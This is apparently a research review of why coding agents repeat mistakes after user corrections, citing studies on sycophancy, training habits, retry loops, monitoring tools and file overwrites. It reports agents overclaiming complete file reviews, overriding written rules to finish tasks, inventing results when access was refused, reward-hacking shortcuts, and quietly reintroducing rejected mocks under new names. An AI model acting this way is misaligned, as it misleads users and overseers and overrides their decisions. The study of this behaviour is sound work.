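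| Model | Algorithm programs (%) | Student coursework (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.3 | 71.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.0 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.0 | – |

The 71.7% figure comes from only ten codebases. It is also hard to interpret because the detector matched words in the model's reasoning as well as in its reply. An agent could count as contradicting itself if it considered stopping and then found something worth fixing, or if it made an edit and then asked the user for a more specific goal.

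Jiang and colleagues report that 72.0% of the detector's matches were in turns without edits. The detector correctly flagged 430 such turns, so it must have flagged about 430 / 0.72 = 597 turns in all, about 167 of them with edits. Jiang and colleagues count those 167 turns as errors when they measure the detector's precision, but as contradictions when they measure the agents' behaviour. Some are probably real contradictions and others false alarms. They also tuned the detector on the algorithm programs, so it may produce more false alarms on the coursework, which produced the highest figure.

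An agent that stopped editing could start again later. On the algorithm programs, Claude Opus 4.8 was the quickest to leave the code unchanged, after an average of 3.24 turns, but its edits over the remaining turns totalled 6.69 times the size of the original program. The user had asked again each time, which is a reason to resume work. These agents weren't breaking a correction, so the result mainly shows how easily an agent can abandon a stated decision when it gets a new request.

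### Dishonesty, agreeableness or a weak connection

An acknowledgement would be dishonest if the model knew it was false and made it to mislead the user. The best evidence on this is about reports of finished work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed complete coverage in its final report or didn't disclose that it had skipped files.

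Many of these reports contradicted the agents' own tool calls, so missing information doesn't easily explain them. But the study deliberately leaves out intent, and it didn't involve user corrections. A broken promise is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a false report, since the model may not have planned to break it. Deception is also a poor explanation for the contradictions in the refactoring study, because the user could see the edits.

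Training could instead have made agents too agreeable. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Shin argues that a gap between promises and actions is inevitable if training rewards the text of a reply without observing the agent's actions. Such training would leave the actions undetermined, but it wouldn't necessarily push them away from what the agent promised. Shin's argument also doesn't fully apply to a model such as Cursor's Composer, whose training draws on what users do with its work.

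Some evidence suggests that agents defer to users too easily. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents made unnecessary edits after 56–80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. When the agents first recorded which parts of the code had passed tests and then responded, the range fell to 23–50%.

A general tendency to act could produce similar results. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* gave agents 200 bug reports about problems that someone had already fixed. Five recent models proposed unwanted code changes in 35% to 65% of cases, though no user pressed them repeatedly. But a bug report is a request, so the result doesn't rule out agreeableness.

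Models also differ too much for agreeableness to explain everything. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) questioned five older models' answers to mathematics problems. GPT-4o kept more than 70% of its wrong answers, while a DeepSeek model kept only 56.6% of its correct ones when asked "Are you sure?" None of these studies tested the explanation directly by training otherwise identical models with different rewards.

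The remaining possibility is that what an agent says is only weakly connected to what it does. This fits the finding that agents also change work when they haven't acknowledged a correction. In Lin and colleagues' writing tasks, at least 10.3% of conversations included a revision that the agent didn't acknowledge. An agent trying to deceive the user would have little reason to hide a change the user had asked for. In the study of mistaken complaints, agents damaged working code even when they hadn't explicitly agreed with the user.

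Saying that acknowledgement and revision are weakly connected describes the behaviour better than it explains it, and training may have produced the weak connection. There is still some connection, since the two must have occurred together in at least 93.5 + 86.4 − 100 = 79.9% of cases in the coding dialogues.

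## Training habits that return after a correction

An agent can accept a correction and still go back to its old habit, because the correction changes the context but not the model's weights, which encode the habit. A model that tends to write `npm install` when a JavaScript project needs a library still has that tendency after the user says "never npm", so the correction has to outweigh it each time the agent installs a library.

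### How a correction shifts the odds

A training prior is what a model tends to produce before taking the context into account. It comes from the text and code in the training data and from later training with rewards. Node.js, the program that runs most JavaScript outside a browser, comes with npm, so models have probably seen npm commands far more often than pnpm commands.

At each step, the model scores every possible next token based on its weights and the context. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the software running the model usually picks a token at random according to them. A correction in the context changes the scores. Widening the gap between two tokens' scores by a fixed amount multiplies the odds of one over the other by a fixed factor, so a correction can make the habit very unlikely but never quite impossible.

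Suppose a model would choose npm 95% of the time without a correction and pnpm 5%, which is odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that a fresh correction divides the odds of npm by 1,000, and that an older one, far back in a long context, divides them by only 100. The chance of npm is then:

- strong habit, fresh correction: odds of 0.019 to 1, or 1.9%
- strong habit, older correction: odds of 0.19 to 1, or 16%
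- no habit either way, fresh correction: odds of 0.001 to 1, or 0.1%

A real model doesn't combine the two influences this neatly, but the example shows why a sentence that works well against a weak preference can sometimes fail against a strong one.

### Defaults in coding agents

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, measured such defaults directly. They removed all similar code from a small Python web application, then asked four agents to add a feature to it. The feature required one of six choices, such as whether to return a task's identifier as a number or as text, and the tests accepted either option. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI. In 359 of 360 runs, the agents picked the same option as one another. Switching to another company's model may therefore not get rid of a habit.

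Habits also affect which tools models choose. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models prefer widely used libraries to less popular equivalents and sometimes replace a cloud service in existing code without being asked.

An instruction file can easily override even a strong default. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents used uv, a newer tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the project's instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects that mention uv are also more likely to be set up for it, so the mention may not explain the whole difference.

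*Harness-IF* compared how well models follow rules that oppose their defaults with how well they follow rules overall. To identify the rules that oppose defaults, the researchers ran some tasks without the rule on nine models to see what most of them did, and labelled other rules by hand. All 12 models in the main test did worse on rules that opposed the defaults than on the full set, by 5.8 percentage points on average. About half of the full set also opposed the defaults, so this figure understates the difference. Separating the two groups gives compliance of roughly 72% for rules against the defaults and 84% for the rest.

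An AI judge helped decide 86.8% of the verdicts, and in a small check a different judge gave the same verdict only 62.1% of the time. But the judge's errors are unlikely to explain the gap, because the gap was larger, at 13.1 points, among the rules that a program could check without a judge.

### Prompts that contradict trained knowledge

Software libraries change after a model's training ends, so what the model learned can conflict with what the user tells it. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 such changes from eight Python libraries, including NumPy, SciPy and pandas. They included only changes released after December 2023 and tested only models whose training data ended before then. The libraries had removed or deprecated a function and recommended a replacement in 45 cases, modified a function in 128, and added a new one in 97.

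The 11 models were GPT-4o mini and members of the DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen families. Each had to write a short program using the updated function. The prompt included a brief description of the change, either alone or with the official documentation. In a further condition, the model also had to reason first and then check its code against the documentation.

| What the prompt contained | Used the update at least partly (%) | Ran successfully, among those (%) | Used the replacement for a removed or deprecated function (%) |
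|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 74.6 | 42.6 | 59.2 |
| Description and documentation | 92.9 | 66.4 | 94.7 |
| The same, with reasoning and self-checking | 95.1 | 73.9 | 99.4 |

The last column is the closest to a correction such as "use pnpm, not npm". The short description named the replacement, yet the models used it only 59.2% of the time on average, ranging from 15.6% for one CodeLlama model to 88.9% for GPT-4o mini. With documentation, reasoning and self-checking, only 3 of 495 attempts failed to use the replacement. The self-check included an instruction to make sure the old function did not appear in the code, so the model received the correction again when it could act on it.

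The other columns are weaker evidence of habit. Without documentation, a model has to guess how a new function works, so the documentation helps by supplying missing facts as well as by countering outdated ones. Also, even under the best prompt, 47.9% of the failures to run came from syntax errors and other mistakes unrelated to the update.

Modified functions were the hardest for the models. With documentation, they used the change 87.1% of the time, and 58.2% of those programs ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most directly with the old way of calling it. Similar names may also cause mistakes. When GPT-4o mini had to use NumPy's new `unique_values`, it wrote the older `unique` instead, even though it had the documentation and had been told to check its work.

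In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to solve short Python problems. They then gave each model the same problem again with a statement that a function it had just used no longer existed. The largest model still used the function in 82.6% of its answers, and the smallest in 94.9%.

In another version, the statement also named a replacement that worked exactly the same way. The largest model then used only the old function in 52.2% of its answers and both functions in 13.8%. So naming a replacement helped the model avoid the old function, though not reliably.

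These statements were false, and a model might reasonably doubt that Python had dropped a basic function. It has no similar reason to doubt a user who says that a project uses pnpm. The models were also very small by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's coding agents.

The same study offers better evidence that the strength of trained knowledge matters. When a prompt stated the wrong capital for a country, the largest model repeated the false answer in fewer than 1% of cases. When a prompt named the wrong winner of an Olympic event, the model repeated the error in 77% of cases. Capitals appear in training data far more often than Olympic results, so the model had probably learned them much more firmly.

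Bae and colleagues also tried to control which source the models followed by changing their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations for prompts with and without a conflicting statement, and used the difference between the two averages to build a steering vector. Adding this vector while the model wrote its answer pushed the model towards its trained knowledge, and subtracting the vector pushed the model towards the prompt.

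The researchers measured the share of answers that switched to the intended source, excluding those that already followed it. On one set of coding problems, pushing towards trained knowledge switched 26–32% of answers, depending on the model, while pushing towards the prompt switched 11–17%. On a second set, the two larger models again switched more often towards trained knowledge, but the smallest switched more often towards the prompt. Most answers already followed training, so the percentages for that direction come from few cases. The experiment shows that a model's internal state partly determines which source it follows, and that even a direct intervention often fails to make a small model follow the prompt.

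### Small chances over a long session

Newer agents do much better when a rule has just been given. In one test, Zhu and colleagues told agents to return identifiers as text, which went against both the agents' default and all the existing code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 89 of 90 runs. When the researchers put a different rule in the instruction files of four open-source projects, the agents followed it and passed the tests in 117 of 120 runs.

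Each of those runs offered one opportunity to break the rule, soon after the agent had received it. A long session can offer many. Suppose an agent obeys a correction 98% of the time at each opportunity, and that the opportunities are independent. The chance of no repeat over 50 opportunities is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So about 64% of such sessions would include at least one repeat, even though the agent nearly always does the right thing. The agent would have to obey about 99.9% of the time to have a 95% chance of getting through all 50 without a repeat. A hook, which is a script that can block a forbidden command before it runs, doesn't depend on the agent obeying.

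Fifty opportunities would be a lot for a rule that only covered installing libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents added a new dependency in only 1.3% of pull requests (sets of changes proposed for a project). But "never npm" also covers the commands that run tests or start the program, and a rule about code style may apply to every function the agent writes.

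Real opportunities are not independent, which can change the result in different ways. Some sessions may be much safer than others, for instance because the correction is clearer. If the agent obeys every time in half of sessions and 96% of the time in the other half, the average is still 98%, but the chance of no repeat rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96⁵⁰, or about 56%. The average number of repeats stays at one per session, but they all occur in the sessions with 96% compliance.

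The first repeat may also make the next one more likely, because it leaves another `npm install` in the context as an example. Suppose the agent follows the correction 98% of the time until its first repeat and 80% of the time afterwards. Over 50 opportunities, the chance of no repeat is still 36%, since nothing changes before the first one, but the average number of repeats rises from 1 to about 4.3. Each successful `pnpm` command could likewise make the next one more likely, in which case the first few opportunities would carry most of the risk.

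### Whether naming the banned thing backfires

Some users suspect that telling a model "never use X" makes it more likely to use X, much as telling people not to think of a white bear makes them think of one. Some evidence from small models supports this, but little evidence applies to coding agents.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The chance of a violation depended on how likely the word had been without the ban:

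p = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76P₀))

Here P₀ is the probability that the model uses the word without the ban, and p is the probability that it uses the word despite the ban. The formula gives a p of about 0.06 when P₀ is 0.1 and 0.39 when P₀ is 0.9. The more likely a word is without the ban, the more likely the model is to use it despite the ban, as the account of training priors would predict.

Naming the forbidden word in the ban raised the word's probability for about 16% of all questions. The share was 27.2% among questions where the ban failed and 12.8% among those where it worked. Rana recommends wording that avoids the forbidden term but did not test whether it works better.

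*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely nine open models were to mention X after the instruction "do not mention X" and up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of them, X was more likely immediately after the ban than after a long stretch of text, but GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no difference. Several of the others were much older and smaller, including GPT-2 Small. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ban, because any recent mention of a word can make it more likely.

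In *Harness-IF*, agents broke 20.8% of rules that banned or limited something and 23.8% of rules that required an action or a minimum amount. The two groups contained different rules, so this isn't a clean test of whether bans generally backfire in coding work, but it gives no sign that they are especially weak. "Use pnpm" may still be a better correction than "don't use npm" because it also specifies what to do.

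### Whether rewards for tests leave user rules untrained

Training by reward could also help explain why habits survive corrections. Developers often train coding models on tasks built from real software changes, with a reward that depends on whether the finished code passes a set of tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, notes that such rewards are based only on the final state of the project, and that unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent".

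If the tests pass, an agent earns the same reward whether it installed a library with npm or pnpm, even if the user asked for pnpm. These training tasks also start from a written request and end with the tests, so they give the model no practice in keeping to a correction that a user makes halfway through.

A reward based on tests can fail to penalise unwanted behaviour, as the Qwen team found when some agents passed by taking shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. After the team added a quality check on the training tasks and monitored how agents reached their solutions, the share of benchmark tasks solved through such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The shortcuts were not violations of user corrections, but the tests don't detect either one.

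*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, gives weaker support. It found that reasoning models were more likely to break the user's constraints when they solved a problem correctly. However, models fine-tuned on long examples of reasoning tended to lose more performance than models trained with reinforcement learning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward is the main cause.

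Agents may also break rules to finish the task, which training on task success could encourage. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested agents in simulated workplaces and examined 1,016 violations of a rule in a document. The rule had appeared in the agent's context in 99.1% of them. In a smaller sample, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting in 87 of 98 cases, and it most often cited the user's goal as its reason for overriding the rule. Arguing for an exception to a rule the agent has just written down is more deliberate than running a stray `npm install`, which might be a habit.

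*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) offers a way to measure an agent's preference for passing tests over following instructions. Its tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass them only by violating the specification. But a high pass rate would not show whether the preference came from the training reward.

The hypothesis is also too simple as a description of current training, because developers can and do reward more than passing tests:

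- *VerIF* (2025) describes rewards for following constraints, with a program checking exact requirements such as length and a language model judging matters such as style.
- The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) makes test results the main reward for a coding model but also scores its behaviour along the way.
- *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) uses tasks that state what must not change, and a single regression reduces the reward to zero.
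- The Qwen team trained on feedback from users as well, which improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one of them.

The reward explanation is plausible but unproven, because none of this work measured how often agents repeat corrected mistakes. A direct experiment would involve training two copies of the same model, one rewarded only for passing tests and the other also for following corrections, and comparing how often each repeats a mistake after being corrected.

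### Repeats that a habit cannot explain

If habits from training cause repeats, agents should return to common practice after a correction. All three repeats in the checkout session fit this pattern. npm is more common than pnpm, programmers often mock payment services in tests, and multiplying by 100 is a familiar way to round prices. But the agent had also made each of these choices earlier in the session, so it could just as well have been copying its own work.

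The two explanations predict different behavior when the agent's first choice was unusual. Suppose an agent starts with pnpm in a project that uses npm, and the user corrects it. A training prior would favor npm, the more common choice, so the correction would be easy to keep. If the agent later went back to pnpm, its earlier commands or something in the project would be a more likely cause.

If an unusual choice stays in the code after a correction, an agent can repeat it even without a training habit that favors it. When Zhu and colleagues filled their application with the opposite of each default, the agents followed the code in 359 of 360 runs, although the task had told them to follow existing conventions. In the open-source projects, the agents had no such guidance, but they still copied the way nearby code handled errors in all 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify.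 These results suggest that a training habit should be weakest where the surrounding code already follows the correction, and strongest where the project offers no example, as when the agent types a command.

Correcting only part of a project changes the agent's choice only some of the time. With three related files in the application, the agents adopted the less usual option 21% of the time when one file used it, 49% when two did and 96% when all three did. It also mattered which files contained the examples. Moving two examples to different files raised GPT-6 Sol's use of the option from 0 of 15 runs to all 15. If a user corrects one file and leaves the old pattern in the other two, the project still contains more examples of the mistake than of the correction.

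## Returning to approaches the user rejected

An agent that has accepted a refusal can still go back to the refused approach when its replacement runs into trouble. The cycle has four steps:

1. The agent proposes or tries approach A, and the user refuses it.
2. The agent switches to approach B.
3. B fails, or seems to.
4. The agent proposes A again or simply carries it out, sometimes under another name.

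In the checkout session, A is the mocked payment service and B is the payment company's real test service. When a test against the real service times out, the agent replaces the service with a mock. If the agent calls the mock a "stub" or an "offline mode", a user skimming the changes could miss that it is the mock they rejected. The Codex user whose banned response templates came back as "fallback handling" described the same pattern.

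Users can also reject an approach after the agent has finished the work. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded coding sessions, counts undoing the agent's work as a rejection. In one *SWE-chat* session, the user reverted work that the agent had committed and asked for a completely different approach.

B may not have failed, either. The user chose the real test service partly because it sometimes times out, so a timeout may have exposed a fault in the checkout page, which should handle a slow payment company. An agent that responds by replacing the service treats a useful test result as a problem with the test.

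Studies of agent failures don't usually count this cycle separately. Most of the evidence is about its parts, such as loops, responses to errors and returns to an earlier state.

### Retry loops

In a tight retry loop, an agent repeats the same failing call, whether or not a user has objected to it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts a loop when an agent calls the same tool with identical arguments for at least three turns in a row. This happened in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's. *CANDID* (2026), a system for computer-use agents, also looks for repeating patterns of two to four actions, so it can catch an agent that alternates between two failing clicks.

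Neither rule would catch the agent bringing back the mock. It does so sixty tool calls after the user refused it, and the new mock may not share a line of code with the old one. A detector would have to compare what the agent is trying to do with what the user refused.

A retry loop can lead an agent back to an approach the user rejected. Suppose the user has rejected using a mock, and the agent runs the real payment test five times and gets a timeout each time. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) advises agents to commit to a different strategy as soon as an edit fails identically. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) enforces a similar rule for computer-use agents. When a separate model classifies the agent as stuck, the harness bans the repeated action and requires an alternative. A rule that forbids only the repeated action still allows the mock, and the agent may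 try it next.

### Why the agent goes back

Several explanations are plausible, but researchers haven't tested them against each other in sessions where a user refused something.

The context may include the user's refusal but not the reason for it. If the user says only "don't mock this", an agent can't easily tell whether they would also object to replaying recorded responses, or to using a mock for only the failing test. If the user adds that the tests must cover declined cards and timeouts, the agent can work out that a stub that accepts every card wouldn't be acceptable either.

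The agent may also see few alternatives. Suppose it gives a mock a weight of 70, the real service 20 and everything else 10, and the refusal cuts the mock's weight to a tenth. The chance that it picks the mock is then:

- while the real service still looks workable: 7 / (7 + 20 + 10) = 19%
- after it gives up on the real service: 7 / (7 + 10) = 41%

The refusal is as strong as before, but the chance that the agent returns to the rejected approach has more than doubled because a competing option is gone. If the agent could generate other options with a combined weight of 50, the chance would be only 7/57, or 12%.

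A failing test adds pressure to return to a rejected approach, because the agent gets a result every time it runs the tests but may not hear from the user until the end of the turn. A mock that accepts every card makes the test pass, and no test checks whether the user allowed the mock.

The approach that replaces the rejected one can also fail late. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of agents working in a terminal. The median step was the seventh for the decisive error and about the sixteenth for the first outward sign of failure. By the time the replacement visibly fails, the user's rejection of the original approach is further back in the context.

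Finally, a summary may omit the refusal or list A as an open option. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies handoffs between agents in which shortening a message can turn an instruction to stop into a caveat. "The user refused mocks" might become "mocks are not preferred", and an agent could easily set aside a mere preference to get a failing test to pass. Recovering the original decision may not help if the agent does so too late. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), one agent retrieved its earlier plan after compaction, but it had already settled on another direction and reported that the planned change was impossible.

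Agents don't seem to have a general tendency to revisit old ideas. In the long machine-learning projects studied in *TraceML* (2026), they almost never returned to an earlier approach, although Codex recovered its previous best score after 89% of its setbacks. These measurements didn't involve users rejecting approaches, but they suggest that a rejected approach comes back mainly because a similar situation leads the model to the same idea again, and less because the agent reviews its options and chooses an old one.

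### Detecting a loop and steering the agent out

Meta built *Wink* to correct its engineers' coding agents when they go wrong. The February 2026 paper on it has no category for an agent returning to an approach the user rejected. This would probably count as specification drift, or as a loop if the agent did it several times in quick succession.

Language models classified about 42,800 recorded runs from five weeks of ordinary use and found at least one kind of misbehaviour in 29.2% of them. The table shows how common each kind was and how often agents recovered after Wink intervened.

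| Misbehaviour | Share of runs (%) | Recovered, one intervention (%) | Recovered, several interventions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | 15.95 ignored instructions; 6.62 made unrequested changes | 87.83 | 78.52 |
| Loops | 5.21 | 94.29 | 73.78 |
| Tool call failures | 14.02 | 91.63 | 87.92 |
| All kinds | 29.2 | 90.93 | 79.07 |

The newer Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions in fewer runs than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.19% against 18.69%), but it got into loops more often (3.59% against 2.18%). Both models now have successors.

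At fixed intervals, a second model reads the run so far and checks it for these misbehaviours. If it finds one, it writes short advice on what to do and what to avoid, and the harness adds this to the agent's context in a reminder that the user doesn't see. For example, an agent that keeps rereading an unchanged file gets advice to use the contents it already has. The check runs alongside the agent to avoid slowing it down, so the advice can arrive late, sometimes after the agent has recovered by itself.

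The recovery rates make Wink look more effective than it probably is. The single-intervention group includes only runs in which Wink didn't intervene again, so it leaves out many of the harder cases. Across runs with one intervention and runs with more, agents recovered in 8,961 of 10,554, or 84.9%. There is also no comparable recovery rate for agents that received no advice.

In a separate comparison that better measures the benefit, the detector flagged misbehaviour in 18.61% of its checks when Wink only monitored and in 15.14% when it also gave advice, a reduction of about a fifth. In a 15-day trial on live traffic, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session.

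These results provide little evidence about whether agents keep respecting a refusal. A language model read only the next 15 steps to judge whether an agent had recovered, so an agent that brought back a refused mock sixty tool calls later would count as recovered. Agents can also ignore advice, just as they ignore corrections. In a sample of runs in which the agent hadn't recovered, it had ignored the advice in 37%.

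### How an error reaches the model

Whether an agent abandons B too early depends partly on how it learns of the failure. In November 2026, Woo, Conde and Reviriego tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (*Same Error, Different Recovery*). The model was supposed to retry after a temporary error, correct the call if it contained a mistake, and stop and tell the user if it couldn't fix the error, such as a denied permission. The researchers varied where the error message appeared, whether the failed call stayed in the history, and whether the model also received a sentence of guidance.

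When a temporary error appeared only in the tool's output, five of the six models in the first experiment retried the call in at most 37% of cases, although retrying was the right response. An agent that gives up on the real payment service after one timeout, for example, will start looking for a substitute sooner than it needs to.

Retrying a payment is risky because a timeout doesn't prove that the payment failed. If the payment went through and only the reply was lost, a second attempt may charge the card again. Woo and colleagues would restrict retry advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

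Removing the failed exchange from the history had a dramatic effect on one family of models. After an error it couldn't fix, Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly:

- 95% of the time when the history was left alone
- 2% of the time when the failed call and its result were replaced by a note at the end of the user's earlier request
- 100% of the time when the failed call stayed and the same note followed in a new user message

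Removing the failed exchange was only part of the problem. When the note came in a new user message, removal lowered the share of correct actions by only 3.8 percentage points across the smaller models and 1.9 across the larger ones. With the note attached to the earlier request, Llama-3.1-8B never stopped in 60 attempts, even with the stronger wording "Do not call any tool again." Excluding the two Llama models that had this problem, keeping the exchange and adding a new message did no better overall than removing the exchange.

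Removing a failure without leaving any note is riskier, because it puts the agent back in the situation that produced the mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this on 24 tasks with a half-billion-parameter model. Removing failures this way raised the share of failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure from 31% to 80%. The model always chose the most likely next token, so an identical context produced an identical call. A model that samples its tokens would vary more, and a model this small is a poor guide to current coding agents. Still, by the same reasoning, an agent is likely to repeat a refused proposal if the harness deletes both the proposal and the user's objection. Keeping the failed call is also risky, since the model may copy it.

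Woo and colleagues also ran a small test that resembles the checkout session. The coding agent Qwen Code had to fetch data from a service and write a result file, but the service refused access. With the ordinary error message, the agent made an average of 7.7 requests when running Qwen3-8B and wrote a file of invented results in 33% of runs. With Qwen3-32B, it averaged 3.8 requests and invented results in 50% of runs. When the harness added a new user message explaining that retrying couldn't fix the error, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs.

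Invented data, like a mock, lets an agent finish a task without the real service. However, no user had forbidden the agent to make up data, so this was not a return to a rejected approach. There were also only six tasks per model.

### Rewinding to an earlier state

An agent can go back to a point before a failed attempt instead of continuing from it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the agent's context and files at each step. When the agent decides it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system restores the context and files from that checkpoint, then adds the note.

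The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, and then removed one part of the system at a time.

| Setup | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2 |
| Full system | 87.8 |
| Without the note about the failed attempt | 51.2 |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9 |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9 |

Rewinding without the note was worse than not rewinding, probably because the agent could make the same mistake again. In another test, the researchers continued each of 50 repeatedly failing runs twice, once with the ability to rewind and once without it. Agents that could rewind finished 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for those that couldn't.

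One case shows why restoring the files matters. An agent using GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an astronomy library while leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It made the repairs, then ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote the damaged files. Without rewinding, it created new damaged files that didn't match the originals. When it could rewind, it restored the files to their state just before it ran the program, which kept the repairs, and then used the right setting.

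No user refused anything in these experiments, and rewinding could erase a refusal. If the agent in the checkout session went back to a point before it proposed the mock, the user's objection would disappear from its context unless the agent had included it in the note. The system also can't undo effects outside the project's files, such as a payment or a message to a customer.

### Agents that operate a screen

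Retry loops are well documented in agents that click and type. *BrowserForge* (2026) found that 29 of 100 runs of a small browser agent ended in a click loop, in which the agent clicked the same spot at least four times without the page changing. In another 22, the agent repeatedly used the back button. Phone agents in *AndroidReality* (2026) sometimes repeated a wrong tap dozens of times after the layout had changed.

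*iOSWorld* (2026) found loops of repeated actions in 60 of 119 failed runs by an open Qwen model, including 38 identical swipes in a row. The rule used to detect these loops was unreliable for the strongest models because it also flagged harmless scrolling. No user had told the agent to stop in any of these cases.

There is much less evidence about what happens after a user steps in. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people intervened when a web agent made a mistake or got stuck. Some who had to repeat a task because of errors took over early. They seem to have expected the agent to fail again, but the study doesn't show how often it would have.

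*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) tested web agents by interrupting them partway through 165 tasks. In one version, the simulated user corrected a mistake in their original request. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed just over half of these tasks within about 15 further actions. Most models almost never succeeded without the correction, so the agents that finished must have used it. But the user was correcting their own mistake, not the agent's, and the success rate doesn't show whether an agent first went back to the old request.

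After a user corrects a computer-use agent, the agent may also have to undo what it has done. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, led agents into a wrong state and found that they rarely tried to return to the earlier one. When explicitly asked to go back, agents succeeded in doing so more often, by about 18 percentage points on average, with the largest gains for general models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An agent could therefore accept that it chose the wrong menu and still leave the wrong setting in place.

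The evidence on returning to rejected approaches therefore comes mainly from studies of coding agents. It is reasonable to expect similar behaviour from computer-use agents, which may see the same page and the same button they chose before, but these studies didn't measure it.

### When to propose a rejected approach again

Returning to an approach the user rejected can be right. The user's reason may no longer apply, the alternative may have turned out to be impossible, or the user may have rejected the approach because of a mistaken belief about it. An agent that never mentioned the approach again would sometimes keep useful information from the user.

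If approach B fails, that alone doesn't justify returning to approach A, which the user rejected, because the failure doesn't answer the user's objection to A. For example, a timeout in a payment company's test service gives the user no new reason to accept a mock they had rejected, but they might well reconsider if the company shut the service down for a month.

Even then, the agent should ask before acting. It should refer to the approach by the name the user used when rejecting it, so that the user recognises it, and say what has changed, whether the original objection still applies, and what else it could try. In the checkout session, the agent could write: "The real test service timed out in three of five runs. You ruled out mocks, and a mock still wouldn't test declined cards or timeouts. I can check how the checkout page handles a timeout, or use a mock for the discount-code tests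 only, if you want to allow that."

If the user agrees, the permission covers only what the agent asked for. For example, if the user allows a mock for the discount-code tests, mocks are still banned in the other payment tests.

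## Undoing fixes the user made or accepted

A user's fix is only text in a file, so an agent that edits the file for another reason can remove it, as the agent in the checkout session did with the user's rounding function. An agent can also remove a fix that it wrote and the user accepted. Cursor users have reported both problems.

### How a fix disappears

The agent may be working from an outdated copy of a file. If it read the pricing file before the user rewrote the rounding function, its context still contains the old function. When it adds the discount code to that version and saves the file, it accidentally overwrites the user's function, which it may never have seen.

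Whether this happens depends on how the agent changes the file. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes two tools in Claude Code. Edit replaces one exact piece of text with another, so adding a discount code elsewhere in the file doesn't change the rounding function. If the text to be replaced includes the old function, the edit fails because that text no longer exists, and Claude has to read the file again. Write replaces the whole file with new text and doesn't merge it with the existing content.

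Rewriting a whole file can undo the fix even when the agent has just read the current version. To change one line with Write, the model has to reproduce every other line, including a rounding function that it would normally write differently. It may revert to multiplying by 100 instead of copying the user's decimal arithmetic.

An agent can also undo a user's fix through git, the program most projects use to store versions of their code. Suppose the discount code breaks several tests, and the agent decides to start over by running `git checkout` on the pricing file, which restores the last saved version. If the user hadn't saved the new rounding function in git, the command deletes it along with the agent's own work. `git stash` also removes the user's changes from the files, but it stores them so that someone can restore them later.

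Finally, the agent may deliberately remove the fix because it looks like a mistake. Exact decimal arithmetic can seem needlessly complex when the rest of the file uses ordinary numbers, so an agent tidying the file might "simplify" it. An outdated rule in an instruction file can also lead the agent to undo a fix. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Codex CLI rewrote working code for this reason in a quarter of its normal runs.

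### What the harness can detect

A harness can record when the agent last read a file and check whether the file has changed since. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested this in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The first test replaced the model with a script that wrote to a file after someone else had changed it. Claude Code's file tool refused the write, but the file tools in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the change. A shell command overwrote it in all three, so a check in the file tool wouldn't stop `git checkout` from overwriting a change either.

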